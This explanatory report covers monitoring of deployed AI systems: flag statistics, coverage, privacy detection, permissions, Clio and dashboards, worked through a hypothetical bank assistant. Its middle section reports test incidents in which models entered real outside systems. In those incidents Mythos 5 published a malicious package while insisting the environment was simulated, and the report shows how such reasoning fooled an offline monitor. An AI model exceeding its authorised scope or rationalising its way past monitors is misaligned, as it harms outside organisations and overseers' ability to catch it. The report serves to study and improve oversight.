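A drop in the number of filter flags may be good news or may mean that the filter has stopped working. The number is a poor guide to harm because 98% of flags are false alarms. If harmful requests doubled to 200 a day, flags would rise by less than 2%, from 5,095 to 5,189. If an update improved the filter's specificity to 99.6%, flags would fall by a fifth with no change in the number of harmful requests. Three other measurements help to tell these explanations apart.

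| Cause of the fall | Known harmful test messages | Requests scored ÷ requests received | Harm found in unflagged samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer harmful requests | Still flagged | Unchanged | No rise |
| Fewer false alarms | Still flagged | Unchanged | No rise |
| Attackers found new wording | Still flagged | Unchanged | Rises |
| Filter broken | Missed | Unchanged or lower | Rises |
| Some traffic bypasses the filter | Still flagged, unless they take the bypass | Lower | Rises, if samples include that traffic |

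Reviewers can tell the first two causes apart by checking a sample of the flags, because the share of correct flags falls in one case and rises in the other.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through outside vendors. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so harmful messages would not have produced any flags.

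Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every human message from the period. The scan marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had potential for both harmless and harmful use. This is fairly reassuring, but the scan may have missed harmful conversations, and reading flagged transcripts can't show how many. Anthropic concluded that other, similar gaps were more likely than it had thought.

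### The share of activity monitored

A monitoring team can miss such a gap if it calculates coverage from the monitor's own log. Every request in that log has been through the monitor, so coverage always comes out at 100%. The bank should take the denominator from an independent record, such as the supplier's bill or the refund service's list of payments. Anthropic had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report, so any total based on that report would have omitted them.

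OpenAI's monitoring coverage was incomplete too. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and their safeguards, examined the company's monitoring of agents that its own staff use. It estimated that between 75% and 94% of these agents' traffic was eligible for monitoring, counting only models that matched or exceeded GPT-5.5, as reported in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The share actually monitored could be lower, since a monitor may not examine all eligible traffic. At the bank, coverage of 75% to 94% would leave between 90,000 and 375,000 tool calls a day unmonitored.

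The unmonitored part of a system may also be the riskiest. If 6% of the bank's tool calls came from an old connection that nobody monitored, and unauthorised actions were ten times as common there as elsewhere, that connection would account for 39% of all unauthorised actions.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

In 2026 several companies found that the most dangerous gap in their monitoring was in testing. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the intrusion surprised OpenAI's officials, and that the company said on 18 August it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

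The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude might have obtained internet access. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had entered the real systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the test environment, had noticed, and nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach.

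The models ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public products because the tests were meant to measure their unrestricted capabilities. Monitoring was also limited. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The paper doesn't give the sample size. A random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six runs, and a 1% sample a 6% chance. The review software would then still have had to detect the problem. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had ample time to raise an alarm.

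The July review missed a fourth incident, which happened in January. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explains that it had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent missed the set containing this incident, where internet access was also available. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, about seven months after the incident.

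Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected the 9.2 million (just under 2%) that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is a good sign, but four incidents make a small test. A scan that detected only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The scan's designers also already knew what those four looked like.

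Later analysis also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July, the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (model behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions). It was somewhat reassured that an internal research model had stopped when it identified its target as real. By September, Anthropic had replayed parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. When it replayed the point where the research model had stopped, the model stopped again only about 5.5% of the time. The company now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

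In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. But clearer evidence that the environment was real barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

Claude Opus 4.7 responded more to information about what it was authorised to do. It identified its target as a real company but generally treated it as within the exercise's scope. In replays, it acted against the target 69% of the time. Adding a business registration record showing that the company was genuine barely changed the rate, to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and the remaining actions mostly involved reading without changing anything. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero. This fits AISI's experience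 with GPT-6 Astra, which rarely exceeded its bounds when its instructions stated them explicitly.

In a separate AISI incident, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI, which published its own report on 4 August, had deliberately allowed internet access, as was then its standard practice. In Anthropic's large review, 6 of 141,006 runs led to an incident. The two rates can't be used to compare how dangerous the models are, because most of Anthropic's runs probably gave the model no route to an outside system.

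### Which monitors would have caught them

Anthropic ran several existing monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against misuse in cyberattacks | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Claude Code's check on each action before it runs | 66% of actions denied | 7% denied | 55% denied |
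| Offline monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | About 1% of actions flagged | Incident flagged, after the model mentioned the harm | About 50% of actions flagged |

The misuse filters look best, but they also responded to the test instructions, before the models had done anything. They flag so much that they would stop nearly every legitimate exercise of this kind, so Anthropic leaves them out of such tests. A high catch rate on three known incidents is little evidence that a monitor is useful unless it is reported with a false-alarm rate on ordinary runs.

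The offline monitor, itself a Claude model, failed on the worst incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. The monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model had not noticed and described the harm. A monitor that depends on a model's own account can therefore fail when that account is wrong or missing. The bank should run one check that reads the assistant's explanation and another that receives only the customer's request, the tool calls and the amounts.

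Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks attempts to leave the test environment before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In the September tests, the new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in these incidents, but engineers had built them in response to the same incidents. Anthropic also asks outside testers to verify that the environment is sealed, tell the model what is off limits and monitor each run continuously.

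A reviewer still has to judge each alert correctly. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company doesn't say why, but the bank can expect similar mistakes from a reviewer who sees 53 false alarms for every real case.

The replays also gave Anthropic a new release test. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The exercise was designed to provoke such actions, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

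### METR's review of Anthropic's assessment

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February. The Next Web reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because the incidents had made it less certain. The rating rests partly on monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company would probably limit the harm from known kinds of misalignment, and an appendix describes the monitors that read transcripts afterwards and the controls that block actions as they happen.

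In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi questions whether those monitors would work. In thezvi's summary, Anthropic argues that a model would have to think about a harmful plan so much that monitors would catch it at least once. thezvi replies that Anthropic overlooked real intrusions until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. thezvi overstates the scale by treating all 141,006 runs as having open internet access, when Anthropic had counted runs in which access was possible. The objection holds even for six runs, because they happened in tests of dangerous abilities, where one would expect the closest supervision.

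METR reached a similar view of the monitoring but accepted the rating. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk was probably low as of July, which they call their best guess. They attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

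Withheld evidence also came up in Anthropic's internal check, in which the company gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to review the draft. According to The Next Web, the review described the section as candid and largely faithful, but criticised Anthropic for fully redacting one of the most informative incidents. A model's review of its own developer is weak evidence, though this one is consistent with METR's.

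METR's review was relatively lightweight and drew only on the internal version of the risk report, so the reviewers could not test the monitors or search the logs. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic made no redactions, and that its feedback led to only minor changes and did not alter their conclusions.

The disagreement about why the risk is low matters more than the agreement that it is low. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, the rating will no longer hold as they improve, unless monitoring improves first. METR's separate investigation of the four test incidents should provide better evidence on that point, because Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and let employees share confidential information.

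## Privacy and access metrics: personal data, permissions and credentials

Privacy metrics track where personal information goes, who sees it and how long it is kept. Access metrics track who or what can reach the assistant, its data and its tools. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, an employee with the correct permissions breaches a neighbour's privacy by opening her conversation out of curiosity. An agent that could open every account in the bank, but never has, is an access problem even though it has not yet breached anyone's privacy.

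### Measuring what happens to personal data

The values are again invented, for one day at the bank.

| Metric | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data in prompts | Customer messages containing personal data ÷ messages checked | 40% |
| Personal data in outputs | Answers containing personal data ÷ answers checked | 55% |
| Personal data in logs | Redacted records that still contain personal data ÷ redacted records checked | 2% |
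| Wrong-person disclosures | Answers revealing data to someone with no right to it ÷ all answers delivered | 2 per million |
| Overdue records | Stored records past their deletion date ÷ all stored records | 1% |
| Staff views | Answers that employees open, and how many lack a recorded reason | 2,540, of which 12 lack a reason |

High values in the first two rows aren't failures, since a customer who asks for her balance should get it. A sudden rise is still worth investigating, because it may mean that an app update has started attaching the full account history to every message.

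The bank can find most disclosures to the wrong person without reading any text. Each trace holds the customer's login from step 1 and the account records from step 5, so software can flag requests where the two belong to different people. This check misses a thief using a stolen login, because the identifiers match. It also misses another customer's details if someone has pasted them into a document the assistant retrieves.

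If the bank logs nine million step records a day and keeps each for 30 days, it should hold 270 million records. If it also holds 2.7 million older records, about 1% of the total is overdue for deletion. That figure covers only the stores the bank knows about, and traces also end up in backups, dashboards and files that engineers export. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the challenges of monitoring, and deleting those logs is at least as hard.

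The number of staff views can't be zero because the quality and safety checks described earlier require people to read 2,500 answers a day: 1,000 to grade quality, 500 that the filter flagged and 1,000 that it nearly flagged. The 12 views without a reason matter more than the total, and so would one employee repeatedly opening the same customer's conversations.

### How detectors find personal data, and what they miss

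Some detectors use rules, such as a search for 16 digits that pass the arithmetic check built into card numbers. Others use small models trained to label names and places, or a large language model prompted to list the personal data in a text. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a chapter of a course on secure AI, suggests scanning a model's outputs with rules or a name-labelling model and blocking an answer before the user sees it.

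Researchers in this field call a detector's sensitivity its recall, and the share of its flags that are correct its precision. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Its high-sensitivity group includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

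| Detector | Overall F1 | Recall on high-sensitivity data |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio (rules plus a small model) | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER (small model) | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter (small model) | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.77 |

Even the best detector missed 23% of the most sensitive items. Presidio found only 2% of partial mentions, such as an initial and surname, compared with 84% for Claude. The sensitivity groups are somewhat unreliable, because two human annotators agreed on them only modestly (a kappa of 0.25). Names and account numbers fall in the medium group, so the last column doesn't cover a bank's most common identifiers.

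The ranking can reverse for fixed-format numbers. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four tools on 1,773 documents that people had annotated by hand. Presidio found the Social Security number in 97% of the documents that had one, Google's tool in 93%, Amazon's in 77% and Microsoft Azure's in 70%. Of the 11 sensitive types recorded, 7 were undetectable by any of the four tools. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Presidio missed no Social Security numbers, while a language model missed 22.3% of people's names in unfamiliar text. The bank should therefore use rules for numbers and a language model for everything else, and treat a message as containing personal data if either flags it.

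*Mind the Gap* also shows how a detector can get worse in a way that reviewers would miss if they checked only the flagged items. When the researchers tested the language model on unfamiliar text, its recall fell from 0.917 to 0.787, but its precision barely changed (0.925 to 0.920).

A detector also cannot measure its own misses. If 10,000 messages a day contain a Social Security number, a redaction tool with 97% recall leaves 300 of them in the logs, and one with 70% recall leaves 3,000. If the bank scans the redacted logs with the same tool, it will find almost nothing in either case. The 2% figure in the first table therefore has to come from human review, or at least from a different detector.

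### Sensitive content without a name or number

A customer might ask the assistant how to hide payments to a divorce lawyer from her husband. A detector that looks for identifiers will pass her message because it contains no name, number or address, but she probably wouldn't want a stranger to read it.

Apparently harmless details, such as routine social activities, can also reveal facts the writer never stated. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin (2025) used such details to infer attributes like age or history of substance use from redacted text. By Xin's measure, Azure's redaction tool failed to protect 74% of the information in one medical dataset.

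*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. The researchers removed messages in which users explicitly identified themselves by traits such as age, gender or religion, then asked a language model to guess each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. Its F1 scores, weighted by group size, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age.

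The model often relied on stereotypes. It misclassified half the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. The paper is also inconsistent about whether place names stayed in the messages. If they did, the country would be much easier to guess. Guessing that someone is a young man in India also reveals much less than his name would. Still, the result is a good reason for the bank to treat redacted logs as personal data and restrict who can read them.

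### Identities, permissions and credentials

An identity is the account under which a person or program acts. A credential, such as a password or digital key, proves that identity, and permissions define what that account may do. An agent needs its own identity because, if the assistant shares an account with a nightly accounting program, nobody can tell from the refund service's log which of them paid a customer.

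*Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* recommends giving software only the privileges it needs, assigning permissions by role, keeping credentials out of program code and turning on audit logs. The metrics below, whose values are invented, show whether the bank follows rules like these.

| Metric | Definition | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Ownerless identities | Accounts and agents with no current employee responsible ÷ all accounts and agents | 14 of 350 (4%) |
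| Unused permissions | Permissions with no use in 90 days ÷ permissions granted | 1,240 of 3,100 (40%) |
| Overdue reviews | Permissions past their review date ÷ permissions granted | 279 of 3,100 (9%) |
| Expired credentials | Credentials that still work after their planned end date ÷ all working credentials | 21 of 700 (3%) |
| Denied attempts | Tool calls that access controls block ÷ all tool calls | 900 of 1.5 million a day (0.06%) |
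| High-risk tool use | Calls that move money ÷ all tool calls | 12,000 of 1.5 million a day (0.8%) |
| Unapproved AI use | Employees whose work devices contact unapproved AI services ÷ all employees | 600 of 20,000 a month (3%) |

The first metric is ownerless identities, because the other metrics depend on it. If the engineer who built an agent has left, nobody can say whether it still needs its permissions or answer for it when it misbehaves. The bank can find these agents by comparing its list of identities with the staff directory every night.

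A low rate of overdue reviews shows only that managers submitted their reviews on time. If they approve all 3,100 permissions and revoke none while 40% go unused, they probably aren't reading the list. When the system enforces a credential's end date, the credential stops working and the worst result is an outage. The 21 expired credentials in the table are more dangerous because they still work, so a thief could use them.

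The number of denied attempts is ambiguous because denials have different causes. Most of the 900 might come from customers whose login timed out, while 57 are the unauthorised actions that the bank's controls stopped that day. A sharp rise could mean an attack or a broken setting. A fall can be worse. If someone raises the refund limit by mistake, the refund service pays requests it used to refuse, and the metric improves because fewer requests are denied.

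High-risk tool use has no correct level, so the bank compares it with the number of disputes, as it does the refund approval rate.

Unapproved AI use, often called shadow AI, includes an employee pasting a complaint letter into a public chatbot or an engineer connecting an unvetted model to the trace store. The bank can count connections to AI services from its own network and devices, but it can't detect an employee photographing a screen with a personal phone. Blocking the services may move people to their phones, so a lower count after a block is weak evidence that the practice has stopped. The bank should also count cases like the engineer's separately from those like an employee polishing a memo, because only the engineer's connection exposes millions of records.

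### Refund rights granted and refund rights used

The bank compares the refund rights it has granted with 90 days of records from the refund service. The assistant paid 12,000 refunds a day, or 1.08 million in total. This example assumes that the three unauthorised actions that got through each day were all refunds between the $200 policy limit and the $500 limit mistakenly set in the software.

| Identity | Right | Uses in 90 days | Decision |
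|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Refund up to $200 to the original card | 1,079,730 | Keep |
| Assistant | Refund $200.01 to $500 to the original card | 270 | Revoke |
| Assistant | Refund to a different card | 0 | Revoke |
| Assistant | Refund many customers at once | 0 | Move to two named employees |
| Pilot agent with no owner | Refund up to $200 | 0 | Disable the agent |
| Probe account | Refund up to $200 from any merchant | 25,920, all from the bank's test merchant | Limit to the test merchant |

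A rule that revoked any right unused for 90 days would get two of these wrong. It would keep the right to refund up to $500, because the assistant used it 270 times, each time in breach of policy. It would also remove the right to issue bulk refunds, which the bank last needed 11 months ago after a payments outage. Usage data shows which rights to question, but someone who knows the policy has to decide which ones to revoke.

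The permission to refund a different card is the best one to remove. Customers lose nothing, and a thief who manipulates the assistant can then send money only to cards that made the original purchases. Lowering the refund limit from $500 to $200 also helps. At 500 refunds an hour, it reduces the most an attacker who controlled every refund could take from $250,000 an hour to $100,000. Before enforcing the changes, the bank can spend two weeks logging the calls they would have blocked.

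The comparison works less well for reading records. Over 90 days the assistant may legitimately open most of the bank's accounts, so its permission to read all of them looks fully used. But each conversation needs only one customer's records. The bank can replace the standing permission with a temporary credential that covers only the logged-in customer's records and expires after 15 minutes. This would also prevent many disclosures to the wrong person.

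### Monitoring as a privacy risk

Every trace copies account data from a heavily guarded database into a log that engineers, reviewers and perhaps an outside dashboard company can open. A thief who steals 30 days of traces gets 270 million records. A bank that uses a rented model to grade every answer creates another copy, because it sends a million answers a day to the model's supplier.

Some questions don't require anyone to read individual conversations. To learn that disputes about hotel charges have tripled, the bank needs only a count and a description. Anthropic built a system called Clio to produce these from free text. It has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, according to an August 2026 update to *Clio* (2024).

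### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the following steps. The example of a customer whose hotel charged her twice shows what each step would do at the bank.

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private information. Her conversation becomes "disputes a duplicate hotel charge".
2. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together.
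3. An algorithm called *k*-means divides the summaries into *k* clusters. It assigns each summary to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the middle of its cluster and repeats. Her summary joins those of other people with duplicate travel charges.
4. The software discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. A model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again leaving out private information.
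6. A further model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.
7. The software arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from "payment problems" down to "duplicate hotel charges", which analysts can browse.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations, the bank's daily volume, would cost $48.81. In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, but it managed only 84% in a second test on harmful topics.

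In a test of the privacy protections, 5,000 real conversations went through the system, and a model rated the text at each stage from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. After the first summary, about 1.5% did, and no cluster description scored 3 or below. The 10% figure is much lower than Zaman and Garimella's 34.5%, at least partly because it covers only information that could identify a person or small group.

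The rating model was 98% accurate on a separate test set. The small number of clusters is a bigger limitation. If the clusters averaged 100 conversations each, as in the paper's cost estimate, the 5,000 conversations produced about 50 cluster descriptions. By the rule of three, finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is still consistent with a leak rate of up to about 6%.

These protections apply when Anthropic studies general usage. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. In one investigation, Clio grouped many accounts that were requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the conversations together revealed a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed.

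### Where Clio falls short

Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can't find a single extreme case. If one customer a month persuades a bank's assistant to reveal a stranger's balance, no cluster will show it. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent.

Small percentages from a monitoring system rest on very few conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from one week involved requests that broke the company's election rules. That is about five conversations, so the true rate could be half or twice the reported one.

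The descriptions can also mislead. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model required to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however trivial. So if the bank asks what the assistant did wrong, it must allow "nothing" as an answer.

The appendix accompanies a pilot in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR used the system to study Claude's users, with about 250,000 conversations for each group. Anthropic staff first read every cluster description and redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them, some for privacy and others for quality or safety. Anthropic then gave the remaining clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in model credits. They couldn't identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source tool. Anthropic plans to raise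 the minimum cluster sizes substantially. The audit is encouraging, but it tested only what was left after human review, so it is weaker evidence of how well the automated steps work alone.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) disputes the audit's scope. The paper shows, using a local copy of Clio and synthetic medical chats, that a determined outsider could sometimes extract private details. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain.

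*Urania* (2025) offers a stronger guarantee, called differential privacy. If *D* and *D′* are two datasets that differ by one protected record, a method *M* must satisfy, for every possible result *s*:

Pr[*M*(*D*) = *s*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) = *s*]

When ε is small, the results look almost the same whether or not that record is included, so they reveal very little about it. Methods achieve this by adding random noise. With ε = 0.1, a standard method would change a count by about 10 on average, which would hardly affect a cluster of 4,000 hotel disputes but would hide a cluster of three. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that a user with several conversations can affect several clusters. The bank would therefore need to protect each customer's whole history, which takes more noise.

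### What each kind of log hides from an investigator

When something goes wrong, investigators usually need the individual records that aggregation removes. In 2025, limits on reading conversations slowed Anthropic's search for its three serving bugs. The bank can keep such records in several ways, each with a drawback.

| Approach | What the bank keeps | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
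| Full logs | Everything recorded | Nothing, but a thief or a curious employee gains the most |
| Redaction | Text without the identifiers that a detector found | Who was involved, and whether two records concern the same person |
| Sampling | Complete traces for a small share of traffic | Most rare events |
| Short retention | Everything, for a limited time | The start of slow faults, and anything reported late |
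| Controlled access | Everything, behind an approval step | Time, and patterns that nobody has permission to look for |

Redacting logs can remove the evidence an investigator needs. If a bank's assistant gives Maria's balance to John, and the log replaces both names with the same label, the leak looks like an ordinary answer. The bank can instead replace each customer's name with a consistent code, which keeps Maria and John distinct, but anyone who obtains the key can recover the names.

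A 1% sample would include, on average, about one of the 90 unauthorised refunds the bank pays in a month, and there is a 40% chance that it would include none. If a fraudster tries 300 versions of the same message, sampling 1% of requests independently captures about three, which may look unrelated. Sampling 1% of customers instead captures the entire attack, but only for about one fraudster in a hundred.

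A 30-day limit on keeping logs would have hindered several of the investigations described earlier. Anthropic first mentioned its routing bug 35 days after the bug began, so an investigation that started that day would have had no logs from the first five days. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its fourth test incident, and by then all the logs from the incident would have been deleted.

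Some business customers of AI suppliers have zero-retention agreements, under which the supplier deletes prompts and answers after processing them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended zero retention for most users of its most capable models and began keeping their data for 30 days. The company's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks involve hundreds of slightly different prompts, and that espionage or extortion campaigns may become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the data. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in specific cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records every view.

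In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system in which software looks for patterns in content that the customer stores or encrypts with its own keys. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, so they can't tell a false alarm from a real attack unless the customer chooses to share more. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders could not yet check the design, because OpenAI had not published the technical details.

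In September Anthropic announced a similar option, which it planned to introduce in phases from the autumn. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials. Flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. This suits a bank whose credentials have been stolen, but it offers less protection if the customer's own security team is responsible for the misuse.

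The bank should probably combine these approaches. It could keep full traces for 30 days and let a few investigators open them, with a stated reason and a log of every view. It could keep traces linked to an open investigation until the case closes. For a year or more, it could keep a record of times, versions, amounts, permissions and a code for each customer, without the conversation text. Investigators could then trace a bad refund from eight months ago to the rule and the permission that allowed it, though they could no longer read what the customer had asked.

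## Dashboards: baselines, thresholds and false alarms

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* defines a dashboard as a prebuilt summary of a service's core metrics, which may also list recent software changes and the engineer on call. People use it to decide what to do. The chapter suggests removing any signal that appears on no dashboard and triggers no alert. The bank can be stricter and tie every chart to a decision, such as rolling back a version or revoking a permission. Metrics that wouldn't affect any decision can be left off the dashboard, and investigators can look them up when needed.

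| Reader | Decisions | Main charts | Period shown, refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Roll back, switch to another region, or wait | Availability, error rate, tail latency, tool-call failures, probe results | 6 hours, every minute |
| Safety or privacy team | Block an attack, widen a review, revoke a permission | Harmful answers, completed unauthorised actions, wrong-person disclosures, monitoring coverage | 30 days, hourly |
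| Executive | Hire reviewers, delay a release, limit what the assistant may do | Acceptable answers with a margin of error, severe incidents, full cost per completed task | 12 months, weekly |

Every chart in all three views should have a vertical line at each change to the model, system prompt, refund rules, filters or permissions. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping a complete, time-stamped record of such changes, and software can use it to draw the lines. When complaints about Claude jumped on 29 August 2025, such a line might have helped Anthropic's staff connect the complaints to that day's load-balancing change.

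However, the lines show only when changes were made. If the bank makes 20 changes a week at random times, a fault that begins at a random moment has about an even chance of starting within six hours after one of them. Changes that a supplier does not announce are not marked on the dashboard.

### One metric, fully specified

A chart labelled "acceptable answers: 97%" is hard to act on unless its readers know what the bank counted and who must respond.

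| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Formula | Acceptable answers ÷ answers reviewed |
| Denominator | 1,000 answers a day, drawn at random from all answers delivered, including refusals but not replies to probes |
| Data source | Reviewers' verdicts, linked to traces; two people grade 100 of the answers |
| Baseline | 97%, the average over four weeks without a known fault |
| Breakdowns | Assistant version, topic, language, account type |
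| Owner | Head of answer quality, with a named deputy |
| Refresh | 5 p.m. daily, for the previous day's answers |
| Threshold | More than 50 bad answers in a day, or a running total above 20 (explained below) |
| Action | Review 500 more answers the next morning; if they confirm the fall, undo the likeliest change |

A four-week baseline period includes both weekends and paydays, but it must not include a fault, or the bank will treat the fault as normal. If the AI system had used last year's refund rules for two of the four weeks, with 91% of its answers acceptable during that time, the baseline would fall to 94%. Service metrics that vary through the day need a narrower comparison, such as Monday at 9 a.m. with earlier Mondays at 9 a.m.

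At the 97% baseline, reviewers find an average of 30 bad answers a day, with a standard deviation of about 5. Chance alone would push the count above 50 only about once in ten years. A limit of 50 bad answers a day corresponds to a fixed minimum of 95% good answers.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating thresholds on a regular schedule and after major changes, and logging each decision. The bank should keep the 95% minimum fixed when the baseline moves, so that gradual declines can't lower it. It should also keep the whole specification in one shared document. Leest and colleagues found that engineers often choose monitoring rules by personal judgement and record them only in chat messages or private notes.

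### Small faults in a large average

Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Suppose the bank's supplier has a similar fault, and the bank's probe is a fairly hard question that healthy requests pass 90% of the time and faulty ones 50%. If the fault affects a share *f* of requests, the average pass rate is:

0.9 × (1 − *f*) + 0.5 × *f* = 0.9 − 0.4*f*

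The rate falls to 83.6% when the fault affects 16% of requests, but only to 89.68% when it affects 0.8%. To tell such a fall from chance, the bank compares a group of probes from before the fault with a group from after it. Two choices determine how many it needs. The significance level is the chance of declaring a fault when there is none, here 5%. Statistical power is the chance of detecting a fault that exists, here 80%. The number of probes in each group is approximately:

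*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the pass rates before and after the fault, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. Detecting the larger fault requires about 435 probes in each group, and detecting the smaller one requires about 140,000. At 288 probes a day, the bank would need a day and a half to collect enough probes after the larger fault began, and 16 months after the smaller one.

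An easier question would reduce the noise, most of which comes from healthy requests that fail. If healthy requests passed 99.9% of the time and faulty ones still passed 50%, detecting the smaller fault would take about 2,900 probes per group, or ten days. However, it is hard to find a question that healthy servers almost always answer correctly and faulty ones often get wrong.

### What breakdowns add

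Separating the results by server helps far more. A faulty server passes 50% of the original probes and a healthy one passes 90%, so the formula gives only about 17 probes per server, though it is rough for such small numbers. A supplier that can send probes directly to each server could collect them in minutes. If probes reach servers at random, it would take about a week to hit the faulty one 17 times. The bank can't see its supplier's servers, but it can compare regional endpoints.

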